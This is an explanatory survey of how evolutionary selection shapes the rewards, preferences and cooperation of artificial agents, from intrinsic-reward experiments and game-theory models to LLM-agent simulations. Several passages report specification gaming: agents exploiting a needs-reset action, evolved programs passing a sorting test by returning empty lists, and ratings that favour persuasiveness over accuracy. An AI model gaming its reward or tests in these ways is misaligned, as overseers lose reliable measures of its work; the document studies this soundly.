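Selection rewards fitness, so it might seem that the ideal inner standard would be fitness itself. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this need not be so. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function determines how much reward each situation brings. They defined the optimal reward function for an agent as

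$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here *A* is the agent, including its learning method, and $R_A$ is the set of reward functions it could have. *E* is an environment drawn from a distribution *P*, *h* is the history of the agent's whole life in that environment, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness the agent collects over that life. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the agent the highest average fitness when it lives and learns in many environments.

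The set $R_A$ includes a reward function that gives the agent reward equal to the fitness it gains at each step, so the optimal reward function does at least as well as that one. An agent that found the best behaviour immediately would gain nothing from any other reward. But real learners have limited lives and learn from what they happen to try. If only eating is rewarded, an agent has to find food by accident before it can learn how to get more. Rewarding useful steps towards food can save much of the time this takes.

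Singh and colleagues tested this on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened one, it stayed half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent ate it during that step. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of meals in a lifetime. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning numbers to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes.

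In one version of the experiment, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function based directly on fitness gave 0.5 for having just eaten and −0.01 for everything else, so every situation brought the same reward until food appeared. The best reward function overall gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening a box worthwhile even when it was empty. Agents with this reward function played with the boxes before the food arrived, so they already knew the way to them when it did. They then ran back and forth and ate from both boxes, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one. Some reward functions led agents to open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

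Selection for fitness can therefore favour agents that pursue something other than fitness. The optimal reward is provably at least as good as the fitness-based reward whenever the fitness-based reward is among the candidates. How much the two differ depends on the learner, its lifespan and the environments. In this experiment, the researchers chose the features a reward function could use, and they searched a list of candidates without simulating a reproducing population. The reward for opening boxes was useful because boxes contained food in every environment they sampled. If food moved elsewhere, agents with this reward would still go to the boxes.

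### Taking an evolved reward out of its environment

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether rewards found by search remain useful in new circumstances. The agents solve puzzles on a grid with keys, doors and boxes. Besides the reward for solving the puzzle, they receive an inner reward for satisfying four "needs" by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or toggling a door or box. Twelve numbers specify how much each need counts, how far an event relieves it and how quickly it returns. Metoyer tried 120 settings of these numbers with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method that samples new candidates around the more successful ones, and another 120 at random. Both searches used the same two puzzles.

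On a third puzzle, which played no part in the search, agents with the best evolved reward learned better than agents with no inner reward, with a bonus for novelty, or with the best random setting. The evolved reward was thus useful beyond the tasks that had shaped it. But it was much less effective than a reward that Metoyer had wired by hand to recognise the relevant key and door, solving the third puzzle in 4 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 for the hand-wired reward.

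The experiment gives less reason to credit evolution itself. On the two original puzzles, the evolved reward did not reliably outperform the best random one. All three finalists from the evolutionary search also scored lower when Metoyer retested them with fresh random seeds, which suggests the search had partly selected lucky results.

Metoyer then gave agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. By using it at the start of an episode, an agent with the evolved setting could immediately get the most inner reward possible in a whole episode. On one of the original puzzles, the average success rate over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below that of agents with no inner reward. Before the search began, Metoyer had published a rule for predicting the outcome from the selected reward's weights, and the rule predicted a collapse. The action did not exist during the search, so the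 search could not select against rewards that would lead agents to abuse it.

### Evolved rewards in social dilemmas

None of the evolved rewards described so far concerned other agents. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved rewards for agents in two games where selfish behaviour harms the group. Five agents at a time collect apples worth one point each. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if waste builds up in a body of water, so an agent has to leave the apples and clean the water for no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only if enough remain nearby, so the group does best if agents leave some unpicked.

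Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its moves, and a reward network, which adds an inner reward to the points the agent earns itself. The inner reward is

$$u(f) = v^{T}\sigma(W^{T}f + b)$$

where *f* lists how much each of the five players has been earning, and *σ* is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Evolution sets *W*, *b* and *v*, which contain 14 numbers in all. Reinforcement learning trains the policy network during play to maximise the sum of outer and inner reward. Fitness counts only the points from the game, so an agent can't gain fitness by inventing a generous inner reward for itself.

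Wang and colleagues varied how they matched agents and which agents shared a reward network. Under random matching, the program drew five players at random from a population of 50. Under assortative matching, it ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank.

| Matching | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Almost no points in Cleanup, rapid depletion in Harvest |
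| Random | One per agent, selected by that agent's points | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | As poor as random matching without a network |
| Assortative | One per agent, selected by that agent's points | High group scores in both games |
| Random | One for all five players, selected by the group's points | About as high |

The first two results fit the well-mixed donation game, where cooperators do worse than defectors. The third is more surprising, since assortment should help cooperators. Learning probably undoes the benefit. Cleaning brings the cleaner no immediate reward, so agents without an inner reward learn not to clean, whoever their partners are. In this design, assortment can help only if agents also have something that makes cooperation rewarding while they learn.

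Shared reward networks worked without assortative matching, but the experiment's design gave them two other advantages. They were copied according to the whole group's points, and all five players in a game used the same reward network. Assortment was therefore complete for the reward networks, because a generous one never had to compete with a selfish one in the same game. The policy networks still met at random and reproduced according to their own points.

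The evolved weights also differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights ended up near zero, and Wang and colleagues concluded that agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two weights were large and had opposite signs, perhaps because agents also needed to stop others from taking too many apples. So selection may have produced a different social preference for each game rather than a general concern for others. All agents knew exactly what the others were earning, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. When the inner reward depended instead on what other players expected to earn in the near future, the results were generally worse and less stable.

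### Preferences that evolve

Economists have their own two-level design, called the indirect evolutionary approach, in which preferences replace reward networks and rational choice replaces learning. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced it in 1992 to explain reciprocal behaviour. Agents choose whatever their preferences rank highest, their choices determine their material payoffs, and those payoffs determine how many copies of their preferences are passed on. An agent may care about fairness or revenge, but satisfying that preference affects its fitness only through material payoffs.

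A preference can raise an agent's payoff by changing what others do. Suppose a partner can take 3 points from an agent, and the agent can then give up 1 point to destroy 4 of the partner's. An agent that cares only about its own payoff never retaliates, because it would lose a point and recover nothing, so a selfish partner will rob it. An agent with a taste for revenge would retaliate, and a partner that knows this leaves it alone. The vengeful agent ends up 3 points ahead of the first agent without having to retaliate. If partners can't see its preference, and vengeful agents are rare, partners rob it too. It then retaliates and ends up 1 point behind the first agent.

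Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, worked out the effect of this visibility. In their model, randomly paired agents from a large population play a game. The agents can have any preferences over its outcomes, and each sees its partner's preferences with a fixed probability *p*. The model also assumes that behaviour settles into an equilibrium much faster than preferences evolve.

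If preferences are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give the players a higher payoff if both used it. If preferences are never visible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, in which no player could raise its payoff by changing strategy alone. In the donation game, the efficient outcome is mutual help and the only Nash equilibrium is mutual refusal.

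Suppose some agents prefer to help a partner who helps them and to refuse one who refuses. If preferences are visible, a few such agents can enter a population of defectors. They recognise one another and earn 2 points each when they meet, and they lose nothing to defectors because they refuse to help them. If preferences are hidden, these agents can't recognise one another and have no advantage.

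Intermediate visibility gives the same threshold as reputation, but for knowing a partner's preferences instead of its past. If nearly everyone helps unless they see that their partner is a defector, defectors do worse when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*.

The result assumes that agents see one another's preferences accurately. An agent that looked like a conditional helper but always refused to help would receive help from everyone, and it could spread just as a defector with hidden preferences could. Software agents that can read one another's instructions come closer to satisfying this assumption than people do, provided that the instructions determine what the agents do.

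### Homo moralis

Even if preferences are hidden, selection can favour something other than selfishness when agents meet their own type more often than chance would give. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, showed that a particular mixture of selfishness and morality is then evolutionarily stable. An agent with these preferences chooses its own strategy *x* against a partner's strategy *y* so as to maximise

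$$u(x,y) = (1-k)\,\pi(x,y) + k\,\pi(x,x)$$

where *π* is the material payoff. The first term is the payoff the agent actually gets. The second is what it would get if its partner acted as it does, so it measures how well the agent's strategy would work as a general rule. The weight *k* is the agent's degree of morality. With *k* at 0 the agent is purely selfish, and with *k* at 1 it considers only what would happen if both players acted alike.

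In the donation game, let *y* be 1 if the partner helps and 0 if it doesn't. The two options are then worth

$$u(\text{help}, y) = (1-k)(by - c) + k(b-c)$$

$$u(\text{refuse}, y) = (1-k)\,by$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves −(1 − *k*)*c* + *k*(*b* − *c*), which simplifies to *kb* − *c*. The agent therefore prefers to help when *k* is greater than *c*/*b*, and is indifferent when the two are equal. This condition is Hamilton's rule with morality in place of relatedness. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the agent helps once *k* exceeds one third. The result does not depend on the partner's choice, so above this threshold the agent helps even a partner that refuses.

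Alger and Weibull found that the stable value of *k* equals the degree of assortment. The reason is easiest to see from the position of a rare mutant. Suppose everyone else plays *x*, and the mutant plays *z*. If assortment is *k*, the mutant meets its own type with probability *k* and the others with probability 1 − *k*. Its average payoff is

$$(1-k)\,\pi(z,x) + k\,\pi(z,z)$$

The moral agent maximises this same expression. A population of moral agents therefore already plays the strategy that would be best for a rare mutant, so no mutant with a different strategy can do better.

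The donation game only loosely constrains the agent's morality. If assortment is one half, agents with *k* at 0.4 and at 0.9 both help, so they earn the same payoffs and leave the same number of copies. Selection favours neither, so *k* can drift between 0.4 and 0.9, much as the evaluation networks drifted in Ackley and Littman's world.

Selection can distinguish between degrees of morality if agents choose how much to give. Suppose that giving an amount *x* takes *x*² points from the giver and adds 3*x* to the partner's score. An agent with morality *k* then gives 1.5*k*. In a population with *k* at 0.5, each agent gives 0.75 and earns about 1.7 points. In a population with *k* at 1, each gives twice as much and earns 2.25. But with assortment at one half, a rare agent with *k* at 0.5 would earn about 2.8 in the more generous population, so its preferences would spread even though everyone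 would end up with fewer points.

The stability result requires a large population, games in which both players have the same options and payoffs, and agents who play an equilibrium without seeing one another's preferences. The model takes assortment as given, so the result doesn't explain how assortment arises. If matching is purely random, the stable *k* is zero, meaning that agents are selfish.

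In the donation game, *Homo moralis* behaves exactly like an altruist that adds *k* times its partner's gain to its own payoff, because both help when *kb* exceeds *c*. They can behave differently in other games. Suppose two agents earn 2 points each if both choose A, 1 point each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If the partner is going to choose B, the altruist chooses B, since a mismatch would leave both with nothing. *Homo moralis* gets a utility of 1 from B and 2*k* from A, so if its morality, *k*, is above one half, it chooses A even though both then get nothing. It does this because A would be better if both players chose it.

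Altruists and *Homo moralis* agents also treat outsiders differently. The outsider in the earlier example gains 300 points when an agent gives up 1, and can never do the same for any agent. An altruist helps if it gives the outsider's gain a weight of more than 1/300. The *Homo moralis* formula gives −1 for helping and 0 for refusing, because an agent that helps loses a point whether or not the other agents help too. A *Homo moralis* agent would therefore refuse at any value of *k*, even 1.

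## What happens when the evolving agents are language models?

The agents described so far began with random genes or a formula that a researcher had chosen. An agent built on a language model begins with what the model learned from a vast amount of human writing, including moral advice, stories about greed and generosity, and textbook accounts of tit for tat. If such agents cooperate, they may be repeating what the model already learned, and selection may have had little to do with it.

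### What the agents inherit

A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The weights stay fixed in all the experiments below, so the agents instead inherit a strategy of a sentence or two, a moral type such as "selfish" that the program expands into instructions, or the choice of which company's model to use.

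A program can copy a label exactly, but to copy a strategy, it can show the parents' text to the model and ask for a new version. The model then acts as the mutation operator, the part of a simulation that produces changes in the copies. Axelrod's genetic algorithm mutated letters at random, whereas a language model can predict what is likely to succeed and write that. This can speed up adaptation, but it can also create a mutation bias, pushing the whole population in one direction before selection has removed any agents.

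### Ten generations of a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents, all running on the same model, play a version of the donation game. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs the agents, and one agent in each pair can give up any amount of its units. The other receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so direct reciprocity is impossible. Indirect reciprocity is still possible because the donor sees what share of its units the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the agent it gave to had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three steps.

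The six richest agents survive. Six new agents receive the survivors' strategies and scores, with a prompt to modify this advice into their own strategy. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. Results with Gemini 1.5 Flash varied, and several runs improved for a while and then collapsed. Cooperation failed to develop in two of Claude's five runs. First-generation agents in those two runs donated 44% and 47% of their units on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population will always end in defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Tit for tat has a similar threshold when it invades a population of defectors, but five runs are too few to confirm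 one here.

Donors could also pay to destroy twice as much of a recipient's wealth as they spent. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and became richer on average than when it was unavailable. Gemini agents used it in 14% and became much poorer.

Selection may not have produced the rise in Claude's donations, which grew by about 4.35% per generation in the best run. Half the agents in each generation are newcomers, so if newcomers gave 8.7% more than the survivors whose advice they had read, the average would rise by 4.35% even if the program picked the survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors and that new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out a mutation bias. They also found that generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the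 best Claude run, but they call this effect weak, and six is about as many as chance would produce in ten generations.

The model added details to the strategies that selection could not have favoured. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with a 40% donation and then match the recent donations it saw. A tenth-generation agent planned to open with 62%, weight the last three donations at 76%, 19% and 5%, and give 7% extra in the final 14% of rounds. Agents never learn how many rounds there will be, so the last rule never affects a score. At least some of the growing complexity must therefore come from how the model rewrites text.

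The outcome also depends on the game. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks for 100 generations. The program copied and mutated their strategies, which were written in English, French or Hindi. Cooperation lasted in every language and on every network, although its stability varied. In the donor game, agents using the same model had lost cooperation.

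### Newer models

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma before play began, then simulated how populations using those strategies evolved. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied their method to four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code. In each run, twelve agents, four of each attitude, went through a Moran process until one attitude had taken over. Agents inherited only an attitude and drew a new strategy from that attitude's set for every match. Without selection, each attitude would take over in a third of runs, which gives a neutral baseline.

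The models wrote their strategies under three different prompts. The plain prompt described the game openly, the disguised prompt presented it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third prompt asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The table shows the share of 500 runs in which aggressive agents took over.

| Model | Plain | Disguised | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
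| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 4% |

All twelve figures are below 33%, so selection worked against aggression. The study's main result, that cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve cases, is weaker evidence because cooperative and neutral agents behave so similarly under the plain prompt. They cooperate almost fully with each other and earn nearly the same, so selection barely favors one over the other. With Claude and the plain prompt, each took over in 49% of runs.

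Aggressive agents do badly partly because the other strategies retaliate. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the plain prompt, an aggressive agent earns 1.24 points a round against a cooperative one, while two cooperative agents earn 3 each. But the models also seem to write poor aggressive strategies at first. Once rewritten, Claude's aggressive strategies earned 2.82 points a round against cooperative agents, up from 1.89, and took over far more often. So the low figures in the first column partly reflect how well a model writes aggressive strategies in a single attempt.

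Errors weakened selection against aggression. When 10% of moves went wrong, aggressive agents took over more often in all twelve cases. When they also started with eight of the twelve places, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, compared with 67% expected by chance.

All 500 runs reuse one set of strategies, so they measure that set precisely but are weaker evidence of what the model would write if asked again. Differences between companies could also reflect coding ability, because each model translated its own strategies into code. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) removed this problem in *Not a Monolith* by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate the strategies of four Chinese models. Under the plain prompt, aggressive agents took over in 1% of runs with Qwen3-Max and 9% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cooperative agents won most often in only six of twelve cases, but in nine with a different translator, which again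 shows how much this count depends on near-ties.

Cooperation was less common in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each choose a model and tell it to be either "collective" or "selfish". Users copy higher earners, and random mutation occasionally changes a user's model or attitude. In groups of 64, the share of users choosing "collective" ended between 9% and 19% across three games. In groups of four, it reached 40% in a public goods game, 18% in a game with a contribution threshold and 56% in a game with a shared resource.

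Willis and colleagues conclude that small groups partly rescue cooperation. Mutation treats the two attitudes alike, so without selection each would average 50%. Relative to that baseline, selection favoured the collective attitude only in the shared-resource game, and only slightly. In the public goods game, small groups mainly weakened selection against it. Each contributed unit in that game is doubled and split equally, so the contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also note that a small group is more likely to consist entirely of collective agents, which then do well together.

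Changing the rules can reverse such outcomes. *CoopEval* (2026) added mechanisms that can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, and with these in place, evolutionary pressure raised cooperative outcomes to 90–100%.

### A hunter-gatherer world

In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave their agents morals instead of strategies. The agents live in a text-based world and need health points to survive. They can gather plants safely or hunt animals, which is risky but easier in a team. They can also share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce.

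Each run starts with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents help everyone and harm no one, even when others exploit them. Reciprocal agents help those who treat them well. Kin-focused agents help only relatives, and selfish agents help nobody, including their own children. Every prompt also tells the agent to value survival and reproduction. Before acting, each agent checks that its plan fits its type. Children inherit a parent's type without mutation, so selection can change how common the four types are but can't create a new one.

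Zhou and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times in four settings, using GPT-5-mini. In the baseline, food is plentiful, and agents talk for two rounds before each action and can see each other's moral types. Each of the other three settings changes one of these conditions. A type counts as surviving if at least one of its members is alive at step 80, so several types can survive the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
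|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality have the most stable outcomes and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting. The totals across settings fit this conclusion, but in the baseline setting kin-focused agents did best and reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones. The baseline is also the only setting they repeated with other models, so their best-replicated result is that kin-focused agents do better than agents with a broader morality. Kin-focused agents dominated in six of eight runs with GPT-5-mini, seven with Qwen-3.5 and five with Kimi-K2.5.

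With only two founders per type, luck strongly affects which types survive. If each founder had an even chance of dying without descendants for reasons unrelated to its morals, such as an unlucky hunt, a type would vanish in a quarter of runs. The settings with four runs are especially hard to interpret. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents survived in three of the four runs and selfish agents in one. If those four survivals had fallen at random among the eight opportunities, a split at least that uneven would occur 49% of the time.

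There was no neutral control, such as a run in which every agent got the same moral instructions and the four type names were only hidden labels for counting. If morals made no difference, each type would be expected to have about 8.5 of the 34 survivals in the table. Reciprocal agents (10) and kin-focused agents (8) are close to that, universal agents (12) are moderately above it, and selfish agents (4) are furthest from it.

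Part of the selfish agents' disadvantage comes from how Zhou and colleagues defined them. Newborns start with very few health points and usually need food from a parent, but selfish parents don't feed their young. Selfish families therefore have trouble surviving even if nobody punishes or excludes them. Zhou and colleagues chose this definition because a selfish agent that looked after its children would be hard to distinguish from a kin-focused one.

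The logs record agents' actions and written reasoning, so they can suggest explanations that a table of payoffs can't. Selfish agents attacked one another when food was scarce because they regarded agents of their own type as rivals. Zhou and colleagues call this self-purging and attribute it to reasoning from selfish values. A model told to be selfish may instead be imitating the selfish characters in its training text, who may fight even when it doesn't benefit them.

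### Putting a model's norms into an evolutionary model

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a language model only to judge behaviour. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person (the donor) helping or refusing to help another (the recipient). Each description states whether the model considers the recipient good or bad, and the model must then call the donor good or bad. The answers give the probability that the model calls the donor good for each of the four combinations of action and recipient. These four probabilities make up the model's social norm.

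Pires and colleagues put these norms into a conventional simulation of 100 people who play the donation game. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only those with a good reputation, and tends to copy whoever earns more. The language model's norm determines the reputations and doesn't evolve.

Almost all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing to. They disagreed about how to judge someone who helps or refuses a bad person, and this had a large effect on cooperation. The table shows how much cooperation four standard norms support when everyone agrees on who is good and who is bad, and the benefit of help is five times its cost.

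| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Cooperation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.24 |

Most of the language models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. It supported the most cooperation when reputations were shared, but almost none when people formed their own opinions and could disagree. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose norm was close to image scoring, supported moderate cooperation in both cases.

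When Pires and colleagues told models to judge in a way that would maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. With shared reputations, image scoring supports less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging. So a model can try to promote cooperation and still choose a norm that reduces it.

In this design the evolving agents have no training text to draw on, so any change in their behaviour comes from the simulation's rules. The language model's contribution is measured separately and in advance. But the design assumes that a model would judge people in real use the same way it judges people in short descriptions.

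### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A model's statements about a game can be quite different from how it plays. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total contributed is below 120, all players lose their remaining units with probability *p*. If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average, so reaching the target is better for the group only if *p* is above one half.

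Huynh and colleagues tested five models, each in groups of its own copies. Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and Grok 4.20 contributed far more. When the risk was zero and a contribution helped nobody, GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing, but the other four models still contributed. When the models were asked separately which plan would earn more, three of them mostly answered correctly at both low and high risk, but they kept contributing the same amount.

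The original prompt did not state the players' goal. In a version specifying that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's average contribution at zero risk fell from about 18 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from about 20 to 1.4, while Grok's hardly changed. For Claude and Gemini, contributing seems to have been a default that an explicit instruction could override. No selection had taken place, so it can't have produced these contributions.

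Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, which is a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least, because the player who gives least in a group keeps most whether or not the group succeeds. At a risk of 0.9, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, but not when selection was weak or some models were left out. Groups made up of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. Huynh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues, in which evolving prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection and stayed prosocial under group selection.

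### Recall, mutation bias or selection?

Cooperation among language-model agents can come from what the models already learned, from how they rewrite strategies, or from selection. If cooperation rises in runs with selection, any of the three could explain it.

The simplest test for recall is to look at the first generation. Claude agents in the donor game gave away about half their units before any selection. Another test is to remove the benefit of cooperation, as the zero-risk game did, and see whether the agents stop cooperating. A third test is to disguise the game. In Zúñiga Bolívar's first study, aggressive agents took over more often with all four models when the prompt hid the game theory. This suggests that cooperative strategies succeed partly because models recognise the prisoner's dilemma, although the disguise may have changed the strategies in other ways.

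To measure mutation bias, researchers can let the model keep rewriting strategies but choose the survivors at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes this neutral condition and also withholds the market's rules from its agents. Vallinder and Hughes suggest comparing newcomers' strategies against a fixed population. Neutral runs are fairly cheap. One of Vallinder and Hughes's Claude runs cost $10.21, so five neutral runs would have added about $51.

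If cooperation rises clearly more in the selected runs than in the neutral ones, selection has contributed. But what selection favours still depends on the model's training. An aggressive strategy fails when the other agents retaliate, and the language model may have learned to write retaliating strategies from accounts of Axelrod's tournaments. What the model recalls from training can therefore shape both the cooperative strategies and the population in which they win. A neutral control can't remove this influence, because the agents that survive at random would have the same training.

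This is a serious problem for testing whether selection can create values, because the starting population already had the value. Axelrod's random strings and Waibel's robots are better evidence on that question, since they had no human text to learn from. To predict how real language-model agents will behave, however, researchers also need to study the learned defaults, since real agents will have them too. Experiments in which selection works against the default are more useful for that purpose, such as the groups of 64 in which the collective attitude became rare.

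## What evolves when selection acts on a test score or a price?

A researcher who wants to breed useful or honest agents has to select on a measurable proxy, such as a test score, and the population adapts to the proxy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures. It concludes that evolution probably surprises them most often when what they select for differs from what they meant to select for.

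In one of these anecdotes, a researcher named Krcah tried to breed simulated creatures that jump. The first score was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored how far a creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off and swung the foot of the pole into the air as they fell head first. This improved their scores nearly tenfold, though they never jumped. In another case, researchers used GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution, to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. Their test checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg's repaired program passed by always returning an empty list.

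A creature that jumps well lifts its lowest point, and a program that sorts well produces ordered lists, but these proxies failed because selection reached unusual designs whose scores no longer depended on the skill. How much selection improves the wanted quality depends on how closely that quality is linked to the proxy among the agents, a relationship for which biologists have an equation.

### How selection on one trait changes another

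For a single trait, breeders use the rule *R* = *h*²*S*. *R* is the change in the population average from one generation to the next, *h*² is the trait's heritability, and *S* is the difference between the selected parents' average and the population average. If the chosen plants are 10 cm taller than average and heritability is 0.3, the next generation will be 3 cm taller on average. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) uses this rule as the starting point for the more general case.

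Russell Lande extended the rule to several traits in 1979:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here $\Delta\bar{z}$ lists the change in each trait's average over one generation, and *β* lists each trait's selection gradient, which is the trait's effect on relative fitness when all other traits stay the same. *G* is a table of heritable variances (how much agents differ in one trait) and covariances (how far two traits vary together). *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) shows how to estimate the gradients from data on which animals survive.

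Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, splits the change in each trait into a direct and an indirect part. With two traits, the equation becomes

$$\Delta\bar{z}_1 = G_{11}\beta_1 + G_{12}\beta_2$$

$$\Delta\bar{z}_2 = G_{12}\beta_1 + G_{22}\beta_2$$

The terms with $G_{12}$ are the indirect part of the change, called the correlated response. Even if trait 2 has no effect on fitness, so that $\beta_2$ is zero, it changes by $G_{12}\beta_1$ each generation.

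Suppose users rate a population of agents, and the agents with the best ratings get copied. Persuasiveness and accuracy are both measured in standard deviations, so each has a variance of 1. Users can't check the answers, so only persuasiveness affects the ratings, with a selection gradient of 0.2. If persuasive agents also tend to be accurate, with a covariance of 0.5, persuasiveness rises by 0.2 per generation and accuracy by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With a covariance of zero, accuracy doesn't change. With a covariance of −0.5, accuracy falls by 0.1 per generation, even though selection doesn't act on it directly.

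If users now check a few answers, giving accuracy a gradient of 0.05, the negative covariance still lowers accuracy overall, by −0.1 + 0.05 = −0.05. This happens even though accurate agents now have an advantage over equally persuasive but less accurate ones. The gradient for accuracy would have to reach 0.1 to stop the decline.

Lande and Arnold found a case of this kind among bugs that a storm had washed up on the shore of Lake Michigan. Holsinger shows from their figures that a larger thorax on its own improved a bug's chance of survival, by 0.58 units of relative fitness per standard deviation. But bugs with a large thorax also tended to have long wings, and the storm killed long-winged bugs more often. The wings contributed about −0.53 to the selection on thorax size, and two other body parts contributed about −0.12. As a result, the survivors' thoraxes were average in size or slightly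 smaller.

The equation has two limits that matter for artificial agents. Long-term predictions usually assume that *G* stays constant, but selection can change it. The equation also covers only measured traits (Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows, 2014), so an evaluator who didn't measure accuracy would have no warning that it was about to fall.

### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* reports a correlated response among language-model agents. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the question.

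Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer, and in the other they paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) of output. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it, picked one of the five most profitable survivors, and had the language model rewrite that survivor's prompt for a new agent. In a neutral control with no payments, the program removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of random others.

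The fines made an agent profitable only if it was right more than 80% of the time, and the token charge made it profitable only if it used fewer than 100 tokens. At the start, the average agent was far from both thresholds and lost a little over 200 units per round in both markets. The experimenters ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per agent, first and last round |
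|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed even though the token charge did not penalize it directly. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral control, so selection did not create the link. The two are linked because the model has to write out the steps of a long multiplication to get it right. Late prompts in the token market included lines such as "Silence is mandatory", and an agent that obeys such a line has to guess the answer.

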